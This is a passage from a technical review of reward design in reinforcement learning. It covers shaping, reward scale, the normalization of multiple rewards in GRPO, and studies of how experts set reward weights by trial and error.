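| Revised set | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

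The first set rewards opening doors, unlocking the locked one, dropping the key afterwards and picking up the target. It penalizes closing doors and picking the key up again after unlocking. The numbers look reasonable, and they satisfy two of the inequalities that Zhou and Li use to prevent loops, ?5 + ?8 ≤ 0 and ?6 + ?7 ≤ 0.

With the first set of weights, agents trained on the ordinary reward machine achieved nothing, while agents trained on the symbolic reward machine, a version that includes counts of past events, did better. The revised set raised performance again. Agents trained on the symbolic machine with values inferred from expert demonstrations did best.

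The first gain came from the machine's structure, since the reward amounts stayed the same. The symbolic machine can cap the total reward for opening doors, whereas the ordinary one rewards every door the agent opens at a given stage.

The other two gains came from changing the reward amounts, since the structure stayed the same. But the symbolic machine's conditions also contain holes, so a new value can change when the agent receives a reward as well as how large it is. Zhou and Li did not try the inferred values in the ordinary machine, so their results show that good amounts add to a good structure, but not whether they could have made up for the poor one.

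In a second experiment, Zhou and Li tested whether any reward amounts that satisfy the designer's constraints would work. They generated three sets of such amounts for each of three tasks and trained agents on them. The third task, ObstructedMaze, has up to nine rooms. Most of its doors are locked and blocked by balls, and the keys are hidden in boxes.

| Task | Random amounts compared with the default reward | Inferred amounts |
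|---|---|---|
| Door-Key, 16 × 16 | Higher performance with less training | Best of all |
| KeyCorridor, larger version | More training needed than with the default | Best of all |
| ObstructedMaze, full version | Competitive early on, but performance tended to fall later | No such decline |

Zhou and Li repeated the test with symbolic reward machines in 2022, and random amounts did even worse on KeyCorridor. Agents trained with them achieved nothing, while agents trained with inferred amounts reached high performance after about as much training as the default reward needed. The default reward in all these tasks is sparse, so on KeyCorridor a designer with a sensible sketch and sensible constraints could have done better by rewarding only success.

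Three assignments per task are too few to estimate how often random amounts fail. They are also not strictly a random sample, because the researchers adjusted the values until they met the constraints. One possible reason for the difference between tasks is that every successful run in Door-Key includes the same three events in the same order, much like the single path in Zhai and colleagues' proof. In KeyCorridor, the agent can open many doors that don't lead to the key, so a badly sized reward can encourage more detours.

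Some researchers avoid comparing the sub-tasks. Han, Dastani and Wang (2024), in *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Automatically Learning to Compose Subtasks*, warn that an agent may fail to learn the best policy if the reward structure is inaccurate or incomplete. Their method needs only a list of sub-tasks. A high-level policy chooses the next sub-task, and a low-level policy earns a reward of 1 for completing it, whichever sub-task it is. The high-level policy learns from the environment's original reward, so the reward of 1 for reaching C could not by itself make the detour attractive. On eight tasks with sparse rewards, the method's advantage over earlier methods grew as the tasks got harder.

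### When intermediate rewards reduce the experience needed

The proof behind potential-based shaping concerns the best policy, and Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly describes it as a guarantee of safety. It does not promise faster learning. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, worked out conditions under which learning does become faster. They assume that the designer can supply a rough estimate Ṽ(s) of the best return V*(s) available from each state, accurate to within a factor β:

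Ṽ(s) ≤ V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s)

The algorithm explores optimistically, treating an uncertain action as though it were as good as it could plausibly be. The estimate Ṽ limits this optimism, because the algorithm never values a state s above βṼ(s). If this limit puts the highest possible estimate for one action below the true value of another, the agent soon stops trying the first action and stops visiting any states it can reach only through that action.

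If the probabilities in the three-stage example are fixed, C and the direct route from A are each worth 0.01. If the designer also estimates C at 0.01 and β is 1.5, the detour is worth at most 0.5 × 1.5 × 0.01 = 0.0075, which is less than 0.01, so the agent can drop it. If β is 2 or more, this upper bound is at least 0.01, so the agent can't rule out the detour.

The benefit depends on how much of the environment the agent can skip. Gupta and colleagues derive an upper limit on the agent's total shortfall compared with the best policy. The limit's main term grows with the square root of the product of the number of remaining states and the number of runs. By this term, the number of runs needed for a given average shortfall is proportional to the number of remaining states, so ruling out half the states halves the number of runs.

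Their simulations support this. In a maze where the agent starts in the middle and the goal lies to the left, shaping helped a lot because it kept the agent out of the right half. It helped much less in a single corridor, where there was nothing to rule out. Setting β to 1.2 or 1.5 made little difference, but very inaccurate estimates slowed learning, especially in mazes with few paths to the goal. The mazes were small, and the purpose-built algorithm uses the estimates to limit exploration instead of simply adding them to the reward. The results are therefore better evidence for what good reward amounts have to capture than for how much time they would save in Door-Key.

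Learning speed also depends on how the sub-goal rewards compare with one another along the route. In the 60-position corridor, Sowerby and colleagues placed a sub-goal at every third position. Ordinary steps gave a reward of −1 and the goal gave +1. When every sub-goal gave −0.7 instead of −1, the agent learned more slowly than with no sub-goal rewards at all. When the sub-goal rewards increased toward the goal, it learned faster.

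To explain such differences, the researchers calculate the subjective discount, which is the lowest the discount factor can go before the target policy stops being best. When it is low, the agent can choose well without looking far ahead. It was about 0.95 for the equal sub-goal rewards and 0.82 for the rising ones, which correspond very roughly to looking 20 and 6 steps ahead. Low values generally went with fast learning, but the fastest learning came at an intermediate value. The method for finding these rewards also needs a full model of the environment, which a designer rarely has.

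*Tiered Reward* (Zhou, Raman and colleagues, 2022; not the Zhou who works with Li) proposes a rule that doesn't need such a model. The designer sorts states into tiers from worst to best, and the agent receives its current tier's reward at every step. The best tier's reward is at most 0, and every other tier's reward must be lower than the next better tier's reward divided by 1 − γ. Since r ÷ (1 − γ) is the return from receiving r forever, the agent always gains by moving up sooner. Rewards that are merely in the right order can still favor a poor policy. On the lava grid, the researchers drew 1000 random sets of rewards with lava below ordinary tiles and ordinary tiles below the goal. For 90.5% of them, the highest-scoring policy was matched or beaten by another policy at both reaching the goal early and staying out of the lava.

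On Door-Key and two other MiniGrid tasks, agents learned faster with tiered rewards than with a step penalty alone or with a step penalty plus potential-based shaping built from the same tiers. On a grid where the agent collects flags in order, learning with the shaping was far slower than even with the step penalty alone. This happened because the potentials were negative. An agent that stays in a tier with potential Φ receives a shaping reward of γΦ − Φ, where γ is the discount factor, and this is positive when Φ is negative. At γ = 0.9 and Φ = −10, for example, the agent receives +1 for every step without progress, which cancels a step penalty of 1 and removes the incentive to try something new. *STO-RL* (2026), which builds potentials from an order of sub-goals proposed by a language model, includes a proof that its shaping avoids this. In runs of T steps, every step without progress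 incurs a penalty as long as γ is above (T − 1) ÷ T, which is 0.99 for runs of 100 steps.

A drawback of the tier rule is that rewards grow very quickly in magnitude. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of −1 per step once the door is open, the rule requires a reward below −100 while the agent holds the key and below −10,000 before it finds the key. Learning algorithms often work poorly with such large values, so Zhou and colleagues rescaled their rewards to lie between −1 and 0. Here, that gives about −1 before the key, −0.01 with the key and −0.0001 after the door, so the rewards in the last two stages are hard to tell apart from the reward at the goal. The researchers blame this effect for slower learning on one task with more than five tiers, even though they had lowered the discount factor to 0.5 to reduce it.

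## Why the overall size of rewards matters to learning algorithms

Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can change what an agent learns. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) trained agents on Catch, a small game in which a paddle has to catch a falling ball. The agents used A2C, a standard algorithm that learns a policy together with estimates of its return. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect play, they scored 0.99 with the original rewards, but less than 0.01 when every reward was multiplied or divided by a thousand.

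The multiplier would do no harm if everything in the algorithm grew along with it. Consider Q-learning with a plain table of estimates that all start at zero. After each step, the agent updates one of them:

estimate ← estimate + α × (reward + γ × best next estimate − estimate)

Here α is the learning rate, which sets how far each update goes. Doubling every reward doubles every estimate, so the agent ranks its actions in the same order throughout training. Most modern algorithms don't have this property, because they contain constants that don't scale with the rewards.

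### Gradients and the learning rate

A neural network has no separate entry for each state. It computes its estimates in layers, and training nudges each layer's weights along the gradient, the direction that reduces the error fastest. Take the smallest possible case, a network whose prediction is w × u, with u in the first layer and w in the last. The update to u is proportional to the error and also to w, and after one such update

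new error = (1 − αw²) × old error

With α = 0.1 and w = 1, each update removes 10% of the error. If the rewards become ten times as large, the predictions must too. If w grows to 10 to produce them, each update multiplies the error by 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9, so it overshoots and leaves an error nine times as large. If the rewards instead shrink by a factor of 10 and w falls to 0.1, each update removes only 0.1% of the error.

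*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) derives the general rule that updates to the lower layers quadruple each time the prediction targets double. *Reward Inflation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gradient for a policy grows only in proportion to the rewards, so multiplying rewards by 10 acts on the policy like a tenfold learning rate.

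Some optimizers, such as Adam, divide each update by the recent size of the gradient, which cancels much of the effect of a constant multiplier. But if the policy and the value estimates share layers, making rewards a thousand times larger multiplies the policy gradient by a thousand and the value gradient by a million, so the value gradient dominates the updates to the shared layers. This may be why A2C failed on Catch with the larger rewards.

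How much reward size matters depends on the task. Luo also ran A2C on simplified versions of two Atari games. On Breakout, it kept at least 77% of its performance at every multiplier from 0.01 to 100, but on Freeway it kept less than 1% at both 0.01 and 0.1.

Rewards can also change size without anyone choosing a multiplier. *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) describes agents that adjust a setting of an evolutionary algorithm while it runs. The rewards varied more on larger problems, so the researchers scaled them by problem size. At size 100, this raised their measure of how often training produced good policies from 0.05 to 0.29, but scaling worked less well on larger problems. A later study of the same task, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), found that with unscaled rewards,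 two popular learning algorithms, DDQN and PPO, stagnated late in training in every run.

### Reward size as exploration temperature

In some algorithms, reward size also changes which policy is best by the algorithm's own standard. Soft actor-critic, which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Soft Actor-Critic*, rewards the agent for acting unpredictably. At each step, it maximizes

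reward + α × entropy

where entropy measures how random the choice of action is. In this formula α is the temperature, not the learning rate. If every reward is multiplied by c, the sum becomes

c × reward + α × entropy = c × (reward + (α ÷ c) × entropy)

The factor c in front changes nothing, so multiplying the rewards by c has the same effect as dividing the temperature by c.

Suppose the agent has two actions, and the better one is worth Δ more. The policy that soft actor-critic aims for picks it with probability

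1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/α))

If an agent chooses between two actions by softmax at temperature 1, and their estimated values differ by 1, it picks the higher-valued action about 73% of the time. Multiplying the rewards by 10 raises the difference to 10 and the probability to 99.995%, so the agent tries the other action about once in 22,000 choices instead of about once in four. If a task requires the better action 20 times in a row, the agent succeeds in about 0.2% of runs with the small rewards and 99.9% with the large ones. But if its early estimates rank the worse action higher, the large rewards leave it almost no chance of discovering the mistake.

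Haarnoja and colleagues saw both failures on a simulated four-legged robot. With small rewards, the policy stayed close to random. With large ones, the robot learned quickly at first, then settled on a poor way of moving because it had stopped exploring. They reported that reward scale was the only setting they had to tune for each task.

Luo's A2C configuration also includes an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.01. With three actions, random play earns up to 0.01 × ln 3 ≈ 0.011 per step. When the rewards are a thousand times smaller, catching the ball earns only 0.001, so the agent gains more by playing at random. This probably explains why A2C failed when the rewards were very small.

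Later versions of soft actor-critic adjust the temperature during training. The designer sets a target entropy, and the algorithm lowers the temperature when the policy is more random than the target and raises it when it is less random. If the rewards grow tenfold, the temperature can grow tenfold too, which restores the balance between reward and entropy. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Adaptive Control Parameters for AUV Stabilization under Current Disturbance* (2023) concludes that the reward scale needs no tuning when the temperature is adjusted this way.

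That is true of the balance between reward and entropy, as long as the temperature can take any positive value. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) trains an underwater robot to follow pipelines and does not let the temperature fall below 0.018. If the designer divided every reward by 100, this floor would have the same effect as a floor of 1.8 at the original scale and could keep the policy far more random than intended.

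Automatic temperature tuning also leaves the gradients for the value estimates unchanged. Lee and colleagues trained soft actor-critic on eight simulated robot tasks while slowly changing the size of new rewards. On each task, they scored the methods they compared from 0 for the worst to 100 for the best.

| Change per 100,000 steps | Reward size after 3 million steps | Average score |
|---|---|---|
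| −2% | 0.55 times | 36.8 |
| None | Same | 68.6 |
| +2% | 1.8 times | 81.3 |
| +10% | 17 times | 46.6 |

The agents also learned from stored experience, in which rewards kept their original size. Growing rewards therefore gave recent experience more weight, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of size. But a larger learning rate does not explain the gain. When the researchers raised the learning rate by 2% at the same intervals and left the rewards unchanged, the score fell to 59.2.

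### Clipping, normalization and squashing

The crudest fix is to clip rewards to a fixed range. DQN, the deep version of Q-learning that first learned to play many Atari games with the same settings, clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn 1600 points, which DQN counted as 1. With clipping, the agent maximizes how often it receives rewards instead of their total.

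Clipping rewards to the range [−1, 1] can remove the differences a designer set between sub-task weights. With the driving reward of +1 per kilometre and −100 per collision, one kilometre makes up for a collision after clipping. In Door-Key, the rewards 10, 9, −9, 8 and −8 become 1, 1, −1, 1 and −1, so picking up the key earns as much as reaching the goal. Clipping preserves the sign of every reward and the size of those already within the range. Dividing all rewards by the largest one would preserve every ratio, but it can leave the smallest rewards hard to tell apart, as with the tiered rewards.

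Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed PopArt, which rescales the network's prediction targets instead of the rewards. It keeps a running mean μ and spread σ of those targets. The network outputs a normalized number g, and the estimate is σg + μ. When μ and σ change, PopArt adjusts the last layer to keep all existing estimates the same. Suppose μ = 0, σ = 1 and a state's estimate is 5, and then larger returns move μ to 100 and σ to 50. Without the adjustment, the output of 5 would now give an estimate of 350. PopArt changes the output to −1.9, so the estimate stays at 50 × (−1.9) + 100 = 5.

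PopArt therefore preserves the exchange rates between sub-tasks. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) tested it on single agents that each learned all 57 games in a standard Atari collection. When rewards were clipped, the median score was 110% of human performance with PopArt and about 60% without it. When agents received the original rewards, the median was 101% with PopArt and close to 0% without it.

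Luo's tests on Catch show that PopArt helps in only one direction. The tests also include Disco103, a learning rule that other researchers found by automated search and that keeps a memory of the training so far.

| Rewards multiplied by | A2C | A2C with PopArt | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 1000 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Disco103 failed with small rewards too when Luo kept resetting its memory to zero. Even with its memory, it scored only 0.14 on a longer version of the game at the smallest reward scale.

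PopArt also subtracts the mean, which matters when every reward includes a large constant. Such a constant can make learning harder even in tasks that never end, where it doesn't change the best policy. At γ = 0.99, adding 100 to every reward adds 10,000 to every value estimate, which makes small differences between actions harder for the network to learn. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) found that this addition hurt all four algorithms it tested, including PPO and soft actor-critic.

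Squashing compresses large prediction targets more than small ones. Disco103 uses

f(x) = sign(x) × (√(|x| + 1) − 1) + 0.001x

which turns 1 into 0.42 and 100 into 9.15. A logarithmic version, sign(x) × ln(1 + |x|), compresses more strongly and gives 0.69 and 4.62. The network learns the squashed numbers, and the algorithm reverses the function to recover an estimate in the original units. If the outcome is certain, nothing is lost.

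When outcomes depend on chance, the network learns the average of the squashed values, which differs from the squashed value of the average. Suppose a manoeuvre has a 10% chance of a crash with a penalty of 100. Its average penalty is 10. The average squashed penalty is 0.915, which converts back to only about 2.7, or 0.6 with the logarithm. An agent with these estimates would choose the manoeuvre over a guaranteed penalty of 5. Squashing therefore preserves the order of guaranteed outcomes but can understate rare, large penalties. Squashing the rewards themselves would change their relative sizes even without chance, shrinking a ratio of 100 to 1 to 22 to 1.

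### Several rewards in language-model training

Developers now train language models on several rewards at once, for example for correct answers, correct format and short answers. A common algorithm is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm adds up the rewards for each answer and computes

advantage = (total reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

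Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Multiplying all rewards by the same number doesn't change the advantages. But dividing by the spread of the total reward also changes the effect of each weight.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proved how closely the advantage follows each reward. If the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation for reward i is

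wᵢσᵢ ÷ (standard deviation of the total)

where wᵢ is its weight and σᵢ its standard deviation. Suppose half the answers are correct, so a correctness reward of 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of 0.5, while a style score has one of 0.05. With equal weights, the correlations are 0.995 and 0.0995, a tenfold difference in influence. A designer could make them equal by giving style a weight of 10. But if the model improves until 99% of its answers are correct, the spread of the correctness reward falls to 0.1, and style now has five times as much influence.

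Ichihara and colleagues trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability scores varied more than the accuracy scores. One model, a version of Llama, learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese. In one example, it rewrote the sentence in simple English and scored 0.99 for readability.

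Their remedy is to normalize each reward separately within the group and then add the results. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does the same, applying the weights to the normalized rewards and then normalizing the sum again across the whole batch. The paper also identifies a second problem with adding rewards before normalizing them. Suppose a prompt has two answers, each scored on two yes/no rewards. If the first answer earns neither reward and the second earns one, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. It gives the same advantages if the second answer earns both rewards, so the better answer gets no extra credit. With separate normalization, the advantages when the second answer earns both rewards double to −1.41 and 1.41.

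| Task and model | Measure | Added first | Normalized separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Japanese, Llama 3B | Preferred to the untrained model's translation | 35.6% | 68.8% |
| English to Chinese, Llama 3B | Preferred to the untrained model's translation | 33.2% | 71.7% |
| Calling software tools, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME), DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | Accuracy | 23.1% | 29.4% |
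| | Answers over the length limit | 10.8% | 6.5% |

The first two rows come from Ichihara and colleagues, who used another language model as the judge, and the rest from Liu and colleagues. On AIME, the untrained model was already 29.8% accurate, but 91.5% of its answers were too long. Normalizing each reward separately therefore shortened the answers with almost no loss of accuracy, while adding the rewards before normalizing them lowered accuracy by nearly seven points. On an easier mathematics test, however, a larger DeepSeek model did slightly better with plain GRPO (94.1%) than with separate normalization (93.9%).

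Separate normalization can also exaggerate rare differences. In a group of 16 answers, each one that is too long gets a length advantage of −1 if half the group is too long, but about −3.9 if it is the only one. If none is too long, the length reward contributes nothing, whatever its weight. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a format reward stopped contributing after about 50 training steps, and adapted the weights during the run.

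Another option is to measure the spreads once and build them into the weights. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, estimated each reward's standard deviation on about 5% of their training data and set each weight in proportion to

emphasis ÷ standard deviation

with an emphasis of 2 for covering the right topics and 1 for length. If the standard deviations were 0.05 and 0.2, the weights would be in the ratio 40 to 5, and topics would have twice the influence of length, as intended. Rare differences are not exaggerated, but the weights go out of date as the spreads change. The trained models beat strong baselines on two datasets, a result for the whole method, including its new topic reward.

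Even when rewards have equal spreads, a weight may not set the priority the designer intended, because some rewards are easier to earn than others. Liu and colleagues kept the weight for correct mathematics answers at 1 and lowered the weight for staying within the length limit. The share of overlong answers hardly changed at weights of 0.75 and 0.5, and clearly rose only at 0.25. They then gave the length reward only to answers that were also correct. With separate normalization, this change raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. After the change, lowering the length weight steadily increased the share of overlong answers, so the designer could use the weight to choose a trade-off between accuracy and length.

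## How well experts set weights by trial and error

Most designers guess a first set of weights, train an agent, watch what it does and adjust. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward function within the past year. Twenty-two had refined their latest one by trial and error, as had all eight of the driving teams that described their process. Fifteen of the practitioners had started from a reward function that someone else had written. To judge the result, 18 watched the trained agent and 15 plotted a performance measure. Only two scored example runs, which shows whether the reward function ranks good runs above bad ones.

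Thirteen practitioners changed the reward because the agent stopped improving, and seven because it found a loophole. They used the same numbers to define the task and to help the agent learn it, so a change made for one purpose could easily work against the other.

### The Hungry-Thirsty grid

Booth and colleagues studied the consequences in Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. A run lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent moves, eats or drinks. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only at the food and when it isn't thirsty. It has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The task measure counts the steps on which the agent isn't hungry. A good agent therefore eats until it gets thirsty, walks to the water, drinks and walks back to the food.

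The designer sets four rewards, written here as [hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, neither]. The task measure corresponds to [0, 0, 1, 1]. The researchers allowed nine values between −1 and 1 for each reward, left out combinations that plainly favoured drinking over eating, and tested 5,196 reward functions.

They trained ten Q-learning agents on each reward function and repeated this with different discount factors and learning rates. They scored each reward function by adding up the task measure over all of training, so a high score required fast learning as well as good final behaviour. In a second experiment, they compared four learning algorithms on 107 reward functions written by people.

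| Settings compared | Reward functions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
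| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean unrelated ones. At 0.07, the better of two randomly chosen reward functions is the same in both settings about 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

Luck in training explains some of the disagreement. With the reward function [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], ten DDQN agents averaged 232,055 steps without hunger over all of training, and ten A2C agents averaged 107. When the researchers trained 30 more agents with each algorithm, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, a gap that was still large but almost half the size smaller. The same kind of luck can affect a designer's choice when they try several reward functions for one or two training sessions each and keep the best.

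### Overfitting a reward function

Booth and colleagues borrow the term overfitting from ordinary machine learning, where it describes a model that fits its training data but does badly on new data. Here the "data" are learning settings, each made up of an algorithm, its adjustable constants and an environment. A reward function r₁ is overfitted to the settings D₁ if there is another reward function r₂ such that

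average task score in D₁: r₁ > r₂

average task score in the wider range of settings D: r₁ < r₂

The researchers retested reward functions on 1000 agents each, and three of those functions show how this works. Suppose D includes discount factors of 0.99, which is D₁, and 0.5.

| Reward function | Score at γ = 0.99 | Score at γ = 0.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] | 99,000 | 10,000 | 55,000 |
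| [−1, −1, 0, 1] | 60,000 | 99,000 | 79,000 |
| [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] | 98,000 | 101,000 | 99,000 |

The first reward function beats the second at γ = 0.99 but has a lower average, so it is overfitted to that discount factor. The likely reason is that it gives −0.05 per step while the agent is hungry and thirsty, but −0.1 once the agent has drunk and is only hungry. At γ = 0.5, a reward five steps away counts for 3% of its size, so distant food can't make up for the extra penalty of 0.05 per step after drinking, and the agent does better by staying thirsty.

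The third reward function does well at both discount factors. It is the task measure, [0, 0, 1, 1], multiplied by 0.55 with 0.05 then subtracted. With PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 human-written reward functions was [0, 0, 1, 1] itself. So the low correlations do not mean that every reward function is fragile. But at the higher learning rate of 0.25, the rescaled task measure scored 54,000, while the best reward function scored 77,000.

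Overfitting also biases research comparisons. If a team tunes a reward function with its own algorithm and then tests a rival algorithm on the same reward, the rival is at a disadvantage. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as an adjustable part of the learning method.

### What 30 experts submitted

The researchers then gave Hungry-Thirsty to 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, including 17 doctoral students and seven advanced undergraduates. Each had 55 minutes to choose a reward function, one of three algorithms, and that algorithm's settings, and could train as many agents as time allowed. The ten best entries won a small bonus. Participants tried an average of 4.1 reward functions. All but one added rewards beyond the task measure, although all three algorithms could learn from [0, 0, 1, 1]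 alone.

To check the submissions, Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each reward function without any learning and compared its task score with the best possible score. Of the 30 reward functions, 25 passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. For the other 16 (53%), the best policy in that layout was not the intended one.

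The researchers also report that 68% of experts (15 of 22) overfitted their reward functions. The 22 exclude participants who tried only one reward function or whose final one failed even in the easiest layout. Participants were counted as overfitting if any reward function they had tried and dropped beat their final one by 20,000 steps, or four steps per run, with at least one of the three algorithms. This test is looser than the formal definition because it doesn't require the final choice to have been better in the participant's own settings. Under a stricter test, which averages over all three algorithms, 11 of 24 (46%) had overfitted.

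One participant tried the weights [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, and then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031. Dividing the second set by 100 gives [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1], which is fairly close to the first. The hundredfold increase in size may explain much of the drop, since deep learning algorithms are sensitive to the scale of rewards.

Professionals usually have more than an hour to set weights, but more attempts don't guarantee success. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that five practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a lunar-landing task about 50 times each, and the resulting agents landed on the pad only 20% of the time.

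### Grading states one at a time

The participants spoke aloud as they worked. From the transcripts, Booth and colleagues concluded that the reward functions were faulty mainly because people graded each state on its own. In 83% of sessions, the participant said roughly that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, so it gets 1, being both is worst, so it gets −1, and the other two states go somewhere in between. Only 30% mentioned that the agent adds rewards up over time.

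One submission, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], looks reasonable as a set of grades. Two needs met earn 1, one need met earns 0.5, and none earns slightly less than zero. But an agent that stands at the water and keeps drinking is hungry and not thirsty, so it earns 0.5 at every step. The intended routine has to beat that average. Ignoring discounting, and assuming that the agent doesn't get thirsty on the way to the food, one round of it earns:

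| Part of the round | Food 3 steps from water | Food 9 steps from water |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food, not thirsty | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 |
| Eat for 10 steps, becoming thirsty on the last | 9 × 1 + 0.5 = 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 3 × (−0.05) = −0.15 | 9 × (−0.05) = −0.45 |
| Drink | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 11.35 in 17 steps | 14.05 in 29 steps |
| Average per step | 0.67 | 0.48 |

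The agent earns more reward by eating when the food is close by, but when the food is far away it earns more by never eating, and its task score is zero. The chance of getting thirsty on the way lowers the averages further, to about 0.62 and 0.39. This agrees with the researchers' check, in which the reward function passed with neighbouring corners and failed with opposite ones.

Lowering the reward for being hungry but not thirsty from 0.5 to 0 would fix the problem. The rewards would still rank the four states sensibly, but the agent would earn nothing by standing at the water. The participant had remarked that a positive reward there was "not the way to go", because the agent would collect it instead of looking for food, but submitted one anyway.

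Experts also struggle to judge reward functions that other people have written. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) showed 11 practitioners pairs of reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty, together with a ranking of 12 example runs. The practitioners picked correctly 65% of the time, where the correct choice was the reward function that trained better agents, and about half of them did no better than chance.

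### Simulated arms that tolerate a wide range of weights

A larger study of a different kind of task found weights much easier to set. Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, trained more than 500 policies to control a simulated human arm, mostly one with 26 muscles. Researchers use such models to predict how people will handle an interface before they build it. Training one policy can take from 12 to 72 hours, so trial and error is expensive. The reward had three terms:

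r = w₁ × bonus − w₂ × distance − w₃ × effort

The bonus is 1 when the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise, the distance is from the fingertip to the target, and the effort term penalizes strenuous or jerky movement.

In the main test, the agent had to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a display. It succeeded in fewer than 25% of trials if either the distance term or the bonus was removed. Without the distance term, its movements were uncoordinated, and without the bonus, it touched the buttons from the side and failed to press them. With both terms and no effort term, every bonus weight tested from 0.5 to 100 gave 100% success, while 0.25 was too low. Very large bonuses only slowed learning, which took 12 million steps at a weight of 8 and 24 million at 100. The distance weight hardly mattered either. Selder and colleagues describe its range as three orders of magnitude,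 but the weights they list run from 0.1 to 10, a factor of 100.

Training was more sensitive to the effort weight. With a distance weight of 1 and a bonus weight of 8, success began to fall at effort weights of 2 or more, depending on how the researchers measured effort. Above 10, agents trained with three of the four effort measures could press only the nearest button or none. Lowering the distance weight caused similar failures with some measures. The distance term in these tests was (1 − e^(−10d)) ÷ 10, where d is the distance, so at a weight of 1 the distance penalty cannot exceed 0.1 per step. An agent that has not yet discovered the bonus has no reason to lift its arm if doing so adds more effort penalty than it removes in distance penalty.

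The bonus weight mattered more in a task where the agent had to keep its finger inside a moving sphere and earned the bonus at every step inside it, instead of once per trial. Weights from 0.125 to 1 worked well, but a weight of 8 made tracking worse.

Selder and colleagues turned these results into a procedure. The designer starts with a distance term and a bonus, keeps the bonus weight small if the agent can earn the bonus repeatedly, and adds an effort term only if the movements are unsteady. They tried the procedure on two new tasks. A typing agent got fewer than 10% of characters wrong after two million training steps, whereas an earlier method had needed five million steps and a staged training programme. An agent that steered a toy car with a joystick parked it every time.

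### What makes weights forgiving

Shi and Knox describe geometrically how much error in the weights is tolerable. Each judgment that one run should score higher than another rules out every set of weights on one side of a flat boundary through zero. The sets of weights consistent with all the judgments form a cone. Any point inside it is acceptable, so a wide cone leaves plenty of room for error.

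By that standard, Hungry-Thirsty also tolerates a fairly wide range of rewards. With the other three rewards in the worked example unchanged, the intended routine earns the most in both layouts as long as the reward for being hungry but not thirsty is between about −0.6 and 0.3. The participant's value didn't need to be precise, but it had to be below 0.3. If the reward is below the range, the agent earns more by staying thirsty when the food is far away.

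One difference between the two tasks is that the agent in the button task can earn the bonus only by pressing the correct button, so a larger bonus makes no other behaviour more attractive. In Hungry-Thirsty, the agent can earn 0.5 per step without ever eating, and every increase in that reward makes never eating more attractive.

Whether the terms conflict also matters. A fingertip that moves toward a button reduces the distance penalty and gets closer to the bonus, so the ratio between those two weights is not critical. The effort term conflicts with both, because the arm saves the most effort by hanging still. Driving has the same kind of conflict. In *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025), a simulated car learned to recover from a skid and avoid an obstacle, with weights of 0.8 for safety, 0.2 for progress and 0.2 for an auxiliary term. The car succeeded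 in 81.8% of runs, and halving only the progress weight lowered this rate.

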